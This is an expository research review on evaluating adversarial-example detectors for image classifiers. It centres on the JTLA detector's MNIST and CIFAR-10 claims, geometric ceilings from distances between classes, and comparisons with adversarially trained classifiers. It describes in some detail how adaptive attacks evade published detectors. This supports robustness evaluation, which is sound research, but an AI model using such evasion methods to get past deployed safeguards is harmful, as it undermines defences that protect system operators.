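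This can hide poor performance at large norms. For example, a point at 8.9 might cover 1,200 attacked images. The detector might miss 22 of the 1,100 images with norms below 6, or 2%, and 38 of the 100 with norms between 6 and 8.9. Its overall miss rate would be 60 out of 1,200, or 5%, although it misses 38% of the larger perturbations.

The largest perturbations may not appear in the plot, because the number of attacked images at any point is capped at 30% of the full test set. The full set contains all the clean and attacked images. Each of the five MNIST test sets has about 2,000 clean images. If the attack changed the label of nearly every one, the full set would have about 4,000 images. The last point would then cover about 1,200 attacked images and leave out the 800 or so with the largest norms.

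The definition of robust risk requires a search that may use the whole budget on every image. JTLA's plot shows an image whose label changes at a norm of 2 at that norm, but an attacker with a budget of 8.9 could keep changing the image until its neighbours looked right at every layer. The plot covers perturbations that happened to have norms of up to 8.9, so it may be weak evidence of how JTLA would perform against an attacker who is free to use that much.

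The attack targeted the JTLA variant that combines layers by Fisher's method. On MNIST, the partial area under that variant's ROC curve fell significantly as the perturbation norms grew, while the variant that uses aK-LPE held up and did better than all the other detectors. Raghuram and colleagues attribute the contrast to the attack having been optimised against Fisher's method, and add that perturbations with larger norms are more likely to succeed. The low miss rate at 8.9 therefore most likely belongs to the aK-LPE variant, which the attack did not target. The attack is still relevant to that variant, because both start from the same neighbour counts. But aK-LPE tests for unusual combinations of values across layers, and an objective that adds the layers together does nothing to avoid them.

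Tramèr probably derived the error rates from a partial area under the ROC curve, since the MNIST plots show average precision and partial areas. An ROC curve never falls, so its height at an FPR of 20% is at least its average height up to that point.

The norm of about 8.9 is also oddly large. Carlini and Wagner's smallest-norm attack needed an average l2 norm of only 2.05 to fool an undefended MNIST network. Either the search behind the 8.9 figure minimises the norm poorly, or it uses most of the perturbation to move neighbours at layers where this isn't needed to change the label, or its norms are in other units. The appendix on the attack gives the pixel range only as an interval from $a$ to $b$. If the norms refer to standardised pixels, 8.9 corresponds to about 2.7 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the claim is far more modest than it looks. Tramèr accepts 8.9 as reported, notes that it exceeds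 the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another class, and concludes that a stronger attack would probably break JTLA. He bases this on that comparison and on the record of robust classifiers, and did not attack JTLA himself.

### Why the smallest perturbations are easy to detect

Early papers on adversarial examples looked for the smallest perturbation that changes a label. Later ones mostly fix a maximum size and look for the most damaging perturbation within that limit. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that the second problem is much easier for gradient descent, because the program can move the image back within the limit after each step. There is no similarly simple way to keep an image on the wrong side of a neural network's class boundary, so a smallest-norm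 search has to combine the two goals, a small perturbation and a changed label, using a weight like $\lambda$, and find a good weight for each image.

The smallest-norm search has a further drawback for testing detectors. It stops almost as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image right beside the boundary between two classes, where few clean images lie. Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, built a detector on this property. They measured how strongly the network's loss responds to small changes in the pixels, and showed that this sensitivity tends to rise as an image gets closer to the boundary. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this sensitivity clearly separated clean images from those produced by three l2 attacks. It did not separate clean images from those produced by l-infinity attacks, which usually end up further from the boundary, so Li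 and colleagues added a second network that inspects the pixels. Their detector reached an AUROC above 0.98 against most attacks.

Li and colleagues conclude that l2 adversarial examples differ intrinsically from normal images. Their derivation supports the narrower claim that images near a boundary have high sensitivity. An l2 attacker with budget left can move the image further past the boundary.

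*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-evaluates Roth and colleagues' detector, which adds noise to an image and measures how the logits change. According to the paper, the detector catches smallest-norm attacks because noise easily pushes their images back over the decision boundary, and it catches PGD because PGD makes the network abnormally confident. An attack can avoid both problems by making an image's logits resemble those of a clean image from another class. Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% for a standard network on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Under the new attack, the rate fell to 17%, or to 10% for a version that uses ten kinds of noise. When the attack also took the noise into account, the detection rate and the classifier's accuracy both fell to 0%.

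JTLA's attack also imitates real images of the wrong class, which is a good idea. But it searches for the perturbation with the smallest norm, which works against that imitation.

### Re-evaluations of published detectors

The re-evaluations described here do not include JTLA, so they apply to it only by analogy. But they cover many detectors, and their results follow a consistent pattern.

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers in 2017. They began with an attack that ignored the detector, and six of the ten already did much worse than their designers had reported. One, a network that reads the classifier's inner layers, had caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the best version they could train caught 81%, while rejecting 28% of clean images. They then designed an attack for each detector with full knowledge of it. None of the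 ten withstood this, though some forced the attacker to make larger changes:

| Detector | Images | Mean l2 norm to fool the classifier alone | Mean l2 norm to pass the detector too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that inspects the pixels | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Variation under dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Density in the last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
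| Separate network that reads inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Variation under dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Of the detectors in this table, the density score of Feinman and colleagues is the most similar to JTLA, since Carlini and Wagner describe it as effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier on a network's features. On MNIST it nearly doubled the perturbation an attacker needs, enough that people begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10 it was useless, because the adversarial image had a *higher* density than the original in 80% of cases. If JTLA behaves similarly, it may offer some protection on MNIST and much less on CIFAR-10.

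An attack can fall well short of the worst case even when the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. Carlini and Wagner's first such attack on the dropout detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They found that their loss function was unsuitable for gradient descent, replaced it, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector mostly withstood an adaptive attack.

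Some detectors fail because they depend on a quirk of the dataset. One of the ten flagged images with unusual weight on their minor components, the patterns that explain little of the variation between images. It worked on MNIST because the pixels at the edge of a digit image are almost always exactly black, and standard attacks brighten them slightly. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and there the detector's measure showed no detectable difference between normal and adversarial images.

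Combining detectors does not seem to help much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that low-distortion attacks succeeded against several combined detectors, which were not significantly more resilient than their components. JTLA combines tests from many layers, though the tests are all of the same kind.

By 2020, designers had largely accepted that they needed adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* estimates that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. Yet it describes successful attacks on all thirteen defences it examined, several of them detectors, even though almost all thirteen had come with adaptive evaluations. The new attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than the original ones. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without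 adapting it to their own. Others had chosen a loss function that was a poor proxy for success, so even optimising it perfectly might not have produced a working attack. The objective of JTLA's attack has this fault, since it can be low while JTLA still rejects the image.

Bryniarski and colleagues identified a similar fault in attacks on detectors generally. Such attacks usually minimise a weighted sum of two losses, one for the classifier and one for the detector. The search may then drive the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the correct label, which wastes part of the budget. Their remedy is to work at each step only on the goal that the image has not yet met, and in one version to avoid steps that undo progress on the other. They tried this on four detectors from leading conferences. The table gives the share of attacks that produced a chosen wrong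 label and passed the detector, at an FPR of 5%, using the better of their two methods:

| What the detector looks for | Images | Original evaluation, l-infinity budget 0.01 | New attack, budget 0.01 | New attack, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of weak spots planted in the network | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Unusual activations in hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
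| Disagreement with a second network that sees a transformed image | CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Unusual relations between neighbouring pixels | ImageNet | 3% | 99% | 100% |

Even when the detectors were strict enough to reject half of all clean images, between 44% and 93% of the attacks succeeded at the smaller budget. The designers of the first two detectors checked the adversarial images and confirmed the results. The last row is weaker evidence, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a different classifier inside it. Their two methods had success rates of 37% and 83% against the hidden-layer detector at the smaller budget, so even closely related attacks by the same people can give very different estimates of a detector's robustness.

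One response is to train the detector on attacks of this kind, as *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes. Each training step needs the strongest attack, which nobody can compute exactly, so the method uses an approximate gradient search instead. A detector trained this way can remain vulnerable to attacks that the search misses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* found this problem in defences that included adversarial training: if the attack used in training often fails to find adversarial examples, the model will not resist a stronger one.

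### Testing the attack instead of the detector

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) presents a test to tell which, without the need to invent a better attack. The test alters the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then checks whether the attack finds it.

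For a given clean image, the test by Zimmermann and colleagues generates many slightly perturbed copies and one or more copies at the edge of the perturbation budget. It replaces only the network's last layer with a simple two-class layer trained to separate the edge copies from the rest, so the edge copies are adversarial examples by construction. The experimenter runs the original attack on the altered network and repeats the procedure for many images. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed at least 95% of the time. They also try random perturbations, and if those succeed nearly as often, the test was too easy to be informative.

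Detectors need two versions of the test, and an attack has to pass both. The regular version plants images that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this version, because the detector may rarely reject anything in the altered task. The inverted version therefore plants images that the detector rejects, and the attack must find an adversarial example that sets off the detector.

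The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed the test. Three of the thirteen were detectors, and one of these had not been independently re-evaluated. The attack in its original evaluation scored 26% on the regular version of the test and 63% on the inverted version, because it did not account for the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that imitates the features of a clean image. It scored 99% and reduced the detector's robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%. For a defence without a detector, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because of a programming error. Correcting the error and searching for longer reduced that defence's robust accuracy from 60% to at most 1%.

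A good attack must pass the test, but passing does not guarantee that an attack is good. Two flawed evaluations passed, one because the test was too easy and the other because the attack worked but the experimenters had called it with the wrong labels. Four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they broke their defences, which suggests that still stronger attacks exist. All thirteen defences concerned l-infinity perturbations. Using the test on JTLA's attack would require adapting the test to l2 norms and to a detector that compares an image with ten classes, since the altered network has only two.

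Evaluation still depends heavily on experts willing to spend time on other people's defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* states that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests this with a benchmark in which language models must write attacks that break published image defences without human help. It describes the task as hard but not intractable for the models of early 2025, and as easier than breaking conventional security systems. Models have improved a great deal since, so those results would be a poor guide to what agents can do now. If agents can do this work reliably, a detector's designer could have them try many independent attacks before publication. An agent might fail because the detector is robust or because the attack was weak, as with a human attacker, but the designer could check the agent's ability by planting an adversarial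 example for it to find.

### Attackers who know less

Defenders of detectors can reply that these tests assume too much, because a real attacker may not know the network's parameters, let alone the detector's threshold. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines nine defences and treats as an open question whether defences that fail against an attacker with full knowledge might still work against a weaker one.

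Papers define partial knowledge differently. Li and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who knows the network but is unaware of any defence, so the attack is fixed. Raghuram and colleagues use the same term for an attacker who knows the network and part of the detector.

Carlini and Wagner found that hiding a network's parameters made attacks on MNIST much harder, but that adding Grosse and colleagues' detector, an extra output class, made almost no further difference. Their attacker trained a substitute network on separate data, attacked it, and sent the results to the real network. Against an undefended network this worked 98% of the time, but the perturbations had an average l2 norm of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for an attacker who knew the parameters. With the extra class, the success rate was still 98% and the norm rose only to 5.3.

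Keeping only the detector secret helped less. On MNIST, 84% of the adversarial images made against a substitute for the detector that reads inner layers also evaded the real one, and making the perturbations 28% larger raised this to 98%. Against the density score, an attacker with 5% of the training data did as well as one with full knowledge. JTLA's attacker also knows the network and lacks only details of the detector, so the missing knowledge is unlikely to explain much of JTLA's success.

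A detector that works only while its parameters stay secret may still be worth using, but its designers have to state that condition. Its error rates are not comparable with the robust accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers, because experimenters normally measure robust accuracy against attackers who know the whole model.

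## Whether the budgets exceed the distance between classes

An attacker who knows nothing about a detector can still defeat it if the budget is large enough to turn one clean image into another. Suppose an MNIST test set contains a 4 and a 9 that are 5 apart in l2 norm, and the attacker's budget is 6. To be robust on the 4, a detector must label the clean 4 correctly, and it must either reject every other input within 6 of it or label that input "4". Those inputs include the clean 9, and both responses are errors when the 9 is the clean image being classified, so no detector can be robust on both images.

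The attacker submits the 9 in place of the 4. This requires no gradients, and no improvement to the detector can stop it, because the 9 is an ordinary clean image.

### A ceiling on robust accuracy with detection

Suppose a test set of $n$ images contains $m$ such pairs, each made up of two images of different classes within $\epsilon$ of each other, and no image belongs to more than one pair. A detector fails on at least one image in each pair, so

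$$1 - R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) \;\le\; 1 - \frac{m}{n}.$$

With 300 pairs among 1,000 images, no detector can exceed 70%. If every image belongs to a pair, $m = n/2$ and the ceiling is 50%.

Each image can count in only one pair. A badly drawn 4 might be close enough to conflict with fifty 9s, but a detector that is not robust on the 4 can still be robust on all the 9s, so the fifty conflicts lower the ceiling by only one image. Because many images may have the same nearest neighbour, the average distance to the nearest image of another class does not determine the ceiling.

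With more than two classes, the true limit on robust accuracy can be below 50%. If a 4, a 7 and a 9 are all within reach of one another, a detector can be robust on only one of the three. If every MNIST image were within reach of every other, the best detector would be robust on only one digit, and its robust accuracy would be about 10%.

For a fixed collection of images, the exact limit is the size of the largest subset without a conflict. A detector can reach this limit by storing the subset, labelling its images correctly and rejecting every other input. It would be useless in practice because it would reject all new images.

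A classifier that has to withstand perturbations of $\epsilon/2$ faces the same conflicts as a detector that has to withstand $\epsilon$. If two images of different classes are at most $\epsilon$ apart, their average is within $\epsilon/2$ of both, and any label the classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them. If they are more than $\epsilon$ apart, no input is within $\epsilon/2$ of both, so the classifier can label everything within that distance of each image correctly. Tramèr's theorem has the same factor of two. Converting to a classifier's budget is useful here because researchers have calculated the limit for classifiers. JTLA's budgets are 8.9 on MNIST and 4.0 on CIFAR-10, so the relevant classifier budgets are 4.45 and 2.0.

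### Measured distances between classes

For 10,000 images from each collection, Risse and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest image of another class, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and duplicates removed. They list the smallest and largest of these distances. The smallest is the distance between the two closest images of different classes. The largest is the distance from the most isolated image to its nearest neighbour from another class, not the distance between the two most dissimilar images. The l-infinity figures support this reading, because the largest distance listed for CIFAR-10 is 0.70, whereas two photographs chosen to be as different as possible would differ by nearly 1 in some colour value.

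The last column of the table gives the largest budget among the detection claims that Tramèr surveyed.

| Images and norm | Smallest distance to another class | Largest distance to another class | Largest budget claimed for a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l2 | 3.03 | 10.18 | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 3.61 | 18.57 | 4.0 |
| MNIST, l-infinity | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

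If the budget is below the smallest distance between classes, there are no conflicts and the ceiling is 100%. If it is above the largest, every image has at least one image of another class within reach. The l2 budget of 8.9 is in the upper part of the MNIST range, while the budget of 4.0 is barely above the bottom of the CIFAR-10 range. Both l-infinity budgets are well below the smallest distance.

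Averages describe typical images better than the extremes do. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives, for each class, the average l2 distance from an image to the nearest image of another class. On MNIST this average ranges from 4.33 for the digit 1 to 7.07 for the digit 0, and the mean of the ten averages is 6.0. On CIFAR-10 it ranges from 8.22 for deer to 10.91 for trucks, with a mean of 9.5.

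These averages support Tramèr's remark that 8.9 far exceeds the typical distance between an MNIST digit and its closest neighbour in another class, though he gives no figure for that distance. Even the zeros, the most isolated digits, have an average well below 8.9. Tramèr adds that an attack with this budget can trivially reduce the detector's accuracy to chance. The averages alone do not establish this stronger claim, because some images have no neighbour from another class within 8.9, and some of the others may have the same nearest one.

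### The lowest possible loss

Finding the actual ceiling requires counting how many non-overlapping pairs the images form. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) did this for two classes at a time in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. They took 2,000 training images of each class, calculated the distance between every image of one class and every image of the other, and marked each pair whose distance was at most twice the classifier's budget. A standard matching algorithm then found the largest number of non-overlapping pairs among these.

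Their theorem states that for two equally common classes, the lowest robust risk that any classifier can achieve is

$$\min_f R^{\beta}_{\text{adv}}(f) = \frac{1 - C}{2},$$

where $\beta$ is the classifier's budget and $C$ is the smallest share of images in each class that must go without a partner. With $k$ images per class and $m$ pairs, $C = 1 - m/k$, so the lowest risk is $m/2k$, or $m/n$. For two classes, the ceiling from the pairing argument is therefore exact, as long as $m$ is the largest possible number of pairs. In *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, Pydi and Jog (2019) give a simpler proof of a similar result. They point out that where the lowest risk is above zero, no algorithm can be completely accurate under attack, even on its own training images.

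The lowest possible robust risk tends to be negligible for small budgets and then to rise quickly. Bhagoji and colleagues work out a simple formula for it when the points of two classes are normally distributed around their centres. If the standard deviation is 1 and the centres are 8 apart, the lowest possible robust risk at budget $\beta$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $4 - \beta$, which is 2% at a budget of 2, 16% at 3 and 50% at 4.

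In their experiments with real images, Bhagoji and colleagues compared threes with sevens on MNIST and cats with horses, the corresponding classes, on CIFAR-10. They also adversarially trained a network on each pair. Training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. They suggest that at these budgets a large fraction of the perturbed images lie close to the boundary between the classes, which makes the problem very hard.

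This is plausible for MNIST, where a classifier budget of 3.8 creates a conflict between any two images up to 7.6 apart, more than the average distance for any digit. It is less convincing for CIFAR-10, where a budget of 1.5 creates conflicts only up to 3.0, and the closest two images of different classes in Risse and colleagues' sample are 3.61 apart. A perfectly robust classifier exists for those images, so something other than overlapping classes probably stopped the training. Bhagoji and colleagues themselves find that an attacker needs a much larger l2 budget on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST to make the best possible classifier no better than guessing.

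### From two classes to ten

With more than two classes, counting pairs is no longer exact. Dai and colleagues build a network in which each point is an image and each conflict is a set of images from different classes that an attacker can turn into the same input. They then look for the best classifier, allowing it to choose labels at random. Let $q_v$ be the probability that the classifier labels image $v$ correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. The values of $q_v$ in a conflict cannot add up to more than 1, because the classifier has only one set of label probabilities for the shared input. The best possible robust accuracy is the largest average of $q_v$ that satisfies all these constraints, which a linear program can find.

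Suppose an attacker can turn any two of three images from different classes into the same input, but not all three. A classifier that randomises can label each image correctly half the time, for a robust accuracy of 50%, while one that always gives the same label to the same input can be robust on only one of the three. The loss that Dai and colleagues calculate is therefore sometimes lower than an ordinary classifier or detector could achieve. A ceiling on robust accuracy based on that loss is still valid, but it may be too high.

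The published exact figures are for a version of MNIST with only the digits 1, 4 and 7, using 1,000 test images of each. The table doubles the published classifier budgets to convert them into detector budgets.

| Classifier's l2 budget | Detector's l2 budget | Lowest possible loss | Ceiling for any detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.25% | 99.75% |
| 2.5 | 5.0 | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| 3.0 | 6.0 | 7.7% | 92.3% |
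| 3.5 | 7.0 | 21.8% | 78.2% |
| 4.0 | 8.0 | 39.9% | 60.1% |

For ten classes, an exact calculation would have to consider groups of up to ten images, which is infeasible for the full training sets. Dai and colleagues instead started with pairs, then added groups of three and four. Leaving out larger groups can only make the calculated loss too low. At small budgets, adding the groups of three and four made almost no difference. With a classifier budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, for example, including 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four did not change the result.

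García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, found the same with different algorithms and 100 images from each of the ten classes. The lowest possible loss, up to about 30%, was nearly identical whether they allowed only pairs or also groups of three. In a smaller test with four classes of 50 images each, they could include every group, and pairs alone gave the exact answer in almost all cases up to a loss of about 30%.

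Conflicts are also more common between some pairs of classes than others. Dai and colleagues calculated the lowest loss for each pair of digits at a classifier budget of 3, and it was far higher for fours against nines and sevens against nines than for the other pairs. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, the worst pair was birds and deer, and both were also hard to separate from frogs.

### What the distances imply for JTLA

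On MNIST, JTLA's miss rate of 5%, false-positive rate of 20% and clean error of about 1% imply a robust accuracy with detection of at least 74% at a budget of 8.9. This is possible only if the conflicts make the best detector fail on no more than 26% of the images.

On the digits 1, 4 and 7, the ceiling is 60% at a budget of 8.0, and it cannot be higher at 8.9. These digits make up about three tenths of MNIST, so even without conflicts among the other seven, the ceiling for all ten would be about 88%. For it to fall below 74%, conflicts would have to lower the ceiling for the other seven to about 80%. Their average distances to the nearest image of another class are between 5.15 and 7.07, so this is very likely at a budget of 8.9. It is not quite a proof, because the averages do not measure how many images share a neighbour.

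JTLA's false-positive rate is at most 20%, so it accepts at least 80% of clean images. If an attacker replaces a clean digit with a clean digit of another class, the detector still receives a clean image. JTLA should therefore miss most attacks of this kind, unless the replacements are unusual digits that it tends to reject. It could have a miss rate of 5% against every perturbation up to 8.9 only if few images had a clean digit of another class within that distance that JTLA accepts.

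The claim that JTLA's MNIST result is geometrically impossible assumes that its norms refer to pixels between 0 and 1, which remains uncertain. If the pixels run from −1 to 1, a norm of 8.9 corresponds to 4.45 on the usual scale. For the digits 1, 4 and 7, the ceiling at that budget is between 98.5% and 99.75%, so conflicts hardly matter. If the pixels are standardised, the norm corresponds to about 2.7, which is less than 3.03, the smallest distance between any two digits of different classes in Risse and colleagues' sample. The ceiling for that sample is then 100%, and the distances between classes are no argument against JTLA's result.

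On CIFAR-10, JTLA's error rates imply a robust accuracy with detection of at least 56% at a budget of 4.0, and the distances between classes do not rule this out on any of these scales. Dai and colleagues put the lowest possible loss at zero for a classifier at a budget of 2.0, which implies the same for a detector at 4.0. The zero must be rounded, since the closest two images in Risse and colleagues' sample are only 3.61 apart, but a few such pairs among thousands of images barely reduce the highest possible robust accuracy. If JTLA's CIFAR-10 norms refer to standardised pixels, a norm of 4.0 corresponds to at most 2.0 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, because values between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5.

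A ceiling near 100% is not evidence that such a detector exists. The best possible classifier in these calculations can be any function, including one that stores every image in the collection with its label and gives each input the label of the nearest stored image. On the stored images, this classifier is robust up to half the distance to the nearest image of another class. It would do much worse on photographs it had not stored. These distances do not show whether anyone can learn a robust classifier or detector from a limited number of training images.

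Only one of the other l2 claims in Tramèr's survey has a budget above the smallest distance between classes. It is the claim for Ma and colleagues' LID detector, which has an implied robust accuracy of at least 99% on MNIST at a budget of 4.2. Judging by the digits 1, 4 and 7, the ceiling at that budget is probably not far above 99%, so the claim can hold only if the detector makes very few errors beyond those the conflicts make unavoidable. Detector designers could easily check such a claim before publishing it, since Dai and colleagues' calculation for the whole CIFAR-10 training set, using pairs alone, took about three minutes at a classifier budget of 4.

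### Why l-infinity budgets rarely reach another class

In the sample used by Risse and colleagues, the smallest l-infinity distance between two MNIST digits of different classes is 0.88. A detector's l-infinity budget of 0.3 or 0.5 is therefore smaller than the distance between any two such digits in the sample. Risse and colleagues point out that to turn one digit into another, an attacker almost always has to change at least one pixel from nearly black to nearly white or the reverse.

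With a budget of 0.5, half that distance, an attacker can turn every MNIST image into the same uniform grey, so a classifier can only guess. In Bhagoji and colleagues' comparison of threes and sevens, the lowest possible loss was almost zero at smaller budgets and jumped to 50% at 0.5. A detector can reject the grey image, so the same budget does not make its task impossible.

On CIFAR-10, the smallest l-infinity distance between images of different classes is 0.27, or about 69 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, which is more than eight times the common budget of 8/255. Risse and colleagues write that any classifier has to trade accuracy for robustness from a budget of about 0.25, where a perturbation can turn an image of one class into an image of another. By the midpoint argument, the trade-off for a classifier can begin at half the smallest distance, about 0.135, while the threshold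 for a detector is the full 0.27. Both are far above the budgets in use. For cats and horses, Bhagoji and colleagues found a non-zero loss only above 0.2, while existing defences had shown robustness only up to 0.1.

The two norms differ so much because l-infinity limits the change to each pixel, while l2 limits the combined change across all pixels. In Bhagoji and colleagues' model with two normally distributed classes, an l-infinity attacker can erase every small difference between the class centres but can only slightly reduce the large ones. Handwritten digits differ mainly in pixels that are black in one image and white in the other, and an attacker with a small l-infinity budget cannot erase those differences. An l2 attacker can flip some of these pixels completely, and flipping about nine is equivalent to an l2 distance of 3.03.

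Distances between classes therefore give no reason to doubt any of the l-infinity claims in Tramèr's survey. Evidence against those claims has to come from stronger attacks or from comparisons with robust classifiers.

### Perturbations that change what the picture shows

The distance to the nearest image of another class in a dataset overestimates how far an attacker has to move an image to change what it shows. Many possible nines are missing from MNIST, and one of them may be much closer to a given four than any nine in the dataset. In Dai and colleagues' results on the digits 1, 4 and 7, the lowest possible loss at a classifier budget of 3.5 rose from 22.8% with 1,000 training images per digit to 25.9% with the full training set. More images mean closer neighbours, so a ceiling calculated from a small test set tends to be too high.

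A simple calculation gives a sense of the distances involved. Some people write a 4 with an open top, and a short line across the gap makes it look like a 9. If the line takes eight pixels from black to white, the perturbation has an l2 norm of $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$, which is below the smallest distance that Risse and colleagues measured between any two digits of different classes. With a budget of 8.9, an attacker could flip 79 pixels. From the mean and standard deviation of MNIST's pixels, 0.1307 and 0.3081, one can also work out how far a typical digit is from a completely black image:

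$$\sqrt{784 \times (0.3081^2 + 0.1307^2)} \approx 9.4 .$$

A budget of 8.9 on the 0-to-1 scale is almost enough to erase a typical digit and more than enough to erase a thin one.

A detector can handle some of these changes better than a classifier can. It can reject a black image or a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9, which counts as a success under the definition of robust risk with detection. But if the budget lets the attacker turn the 4 into an ordinary 9, the detector can reject it only by also rejecting similar nines that people really wrote, which raises its false-positive rate. If it instead labels the image "9", the sensible label and the one any person would give, this counts as an error under the definition because the original image was a 4.

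An l-infinity budget smaller than the distance between classes can still make an image ambiguous. The nearest MNIST digit of another class is at least 0.88 away, but with a budget of 0.4 an attacker can fade the strokes of one digit from 1 to 0.6 and draw those of another at 0.4. A person might read the result as either digit or as neither. A detector can reject this image, but a classifier has to give it the original label to count as robust.

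On CIFAR-10, an l2 budget of 4.0 is much less likely to change the subject of a photograph. Spread evenly, it alters each colour value by about 18 of the 255 brightness steps, which looks like visible noise. Concentrated, it can turn about five pixels from black to white. Neither change would make a truck look like a frog, so it is reasonable to expect a detector to withstand attacks within this budget.

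Nobody has an exact rule for when a budget becomes too large to be meaningful. Risse and colleagues recommend choosing budgets with the distances between classes in mind. García Trillos and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, choosing a smaller budget once even the best possible classifier would fail on 20% of images. For the digits 1, 4 and 7, that happens at a classifier budget just under 3.5, or a detector budget just under 7.

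## How the claims compare with adversarially trained classifiers

The distances between classes limit what any detector could achieve, but for most published claims that limit is close to 100%. Adversarially trained classifiers set a more demanding standard, because their robust accuracy shows what training has achieved on the same images. With Tramèr's reduction, one can compare each detection claim with the best classifier trained so far, tested at half the detector's perturbation budget.

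### JTLA's results as claims about a classifier

On CIFAR-10, JTLA's underlying network mislabels about 5% of clean images. Tramèr reads the detector's results as an FNR of at most 19% at an FPR of at most 20%, for adaptive attacks with l2 norms of up to 4.0. The lower bound on robust accuracy with detection is

$$1 - (0.05 + 0.19 + 0.20) = 0.56 .$$

This implies that a classifier can reach a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an l2 budget of 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of, which Rebuffi and co-authors trained in 2021, reached 10% at that budget.

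On MNIST, JTLA's lower bound of 74% at a budget of 8.9 implies that a classifier exists with a robust accuracy of at least 74% at half that budget, 4.45. The adversarially trained MNIST network in Tramèr's comparison has a robust accuracy of 0% at 4.45.

False alarms account for 20 of the 44 points that JTLA loses on CIFAR-10 and 20 of the 26 it loses on MNIST. If all its other failures were on images whose clean versions it rejects, its robust accuracy with detection would be 80% on both datasets. Its CIFAR-10 error rates are therefore consistent with a robust accuracy with detection of 56% to 80%, and even 56% is more than five times the 2021 baseline.

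### The survey of 14 detectors

Tramèr applied the same arithmetic to 14 detectors published between 2017 and 2021, and 12 had implausible results. He chose the 14 partly for convenience, because their papers report error rates he could convert, so this proportion is not an estimate for detectors in general.

The detectors tested on CIFAR-10 include three others, all published in 2019. Miller and co-authors built a statistical model of each layer's representations and compared its class probabilities with the network's. Ma and Liu's NIC checks whether a network's activations follow the patterns of clean inputs. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma used generative classifiers, which model what the images of each class look like.

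| Images | Detector | Norm | Detector's budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Trained classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grosse and colleagues | l-infinity | 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| MNIST | Ma and colleagues' LID | l2 | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| MNIST | JTLA | l2 | 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yin and colleagues | l2 | 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
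| CIFAR-10 | Feinman and colleagues | l2 | 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Miller and co-authors | l2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | JTLA | l2 | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ma and Liu | l-infinity | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Roth and colleagues | l-infinity | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lee and colleagues | l-infinity | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
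| CIFAR-10 | Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | l-infinity | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

For CIFAR-10, the last column gives the accuracy, under a version of PGD from AutoAttack, of classifiers that Rebuffi and co-authors trained without external data. For MNIST in l-infinity norm, Tramèr attacked a TRADES network by random search. In l2 norm, he used PGD to attack a network that he and Dan Boneh had trained in 2019. Since each baseline comes from a single attack, a stronger attack could only lower the baseline and widen the gap between it and the detectors' claims.

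Ten of the eleven claims in the table exceed the baseline. The survey's other five claims concern ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and four of them exceed the ImageNet baseline. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors imply a classifier more robust than the best available at the time. The exceptions are Roth and colleagues' detector and one by Jha and colleagues, which implies 30% on ImageNet against a baseline of 55%.

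The claimed robustness exceeds the baseline by 4 points for Grosse and colleagues, 7 for Feinman and colleagues, and 45 for Miller and colleagues. A slightly better classifier would match either of the first two claims.

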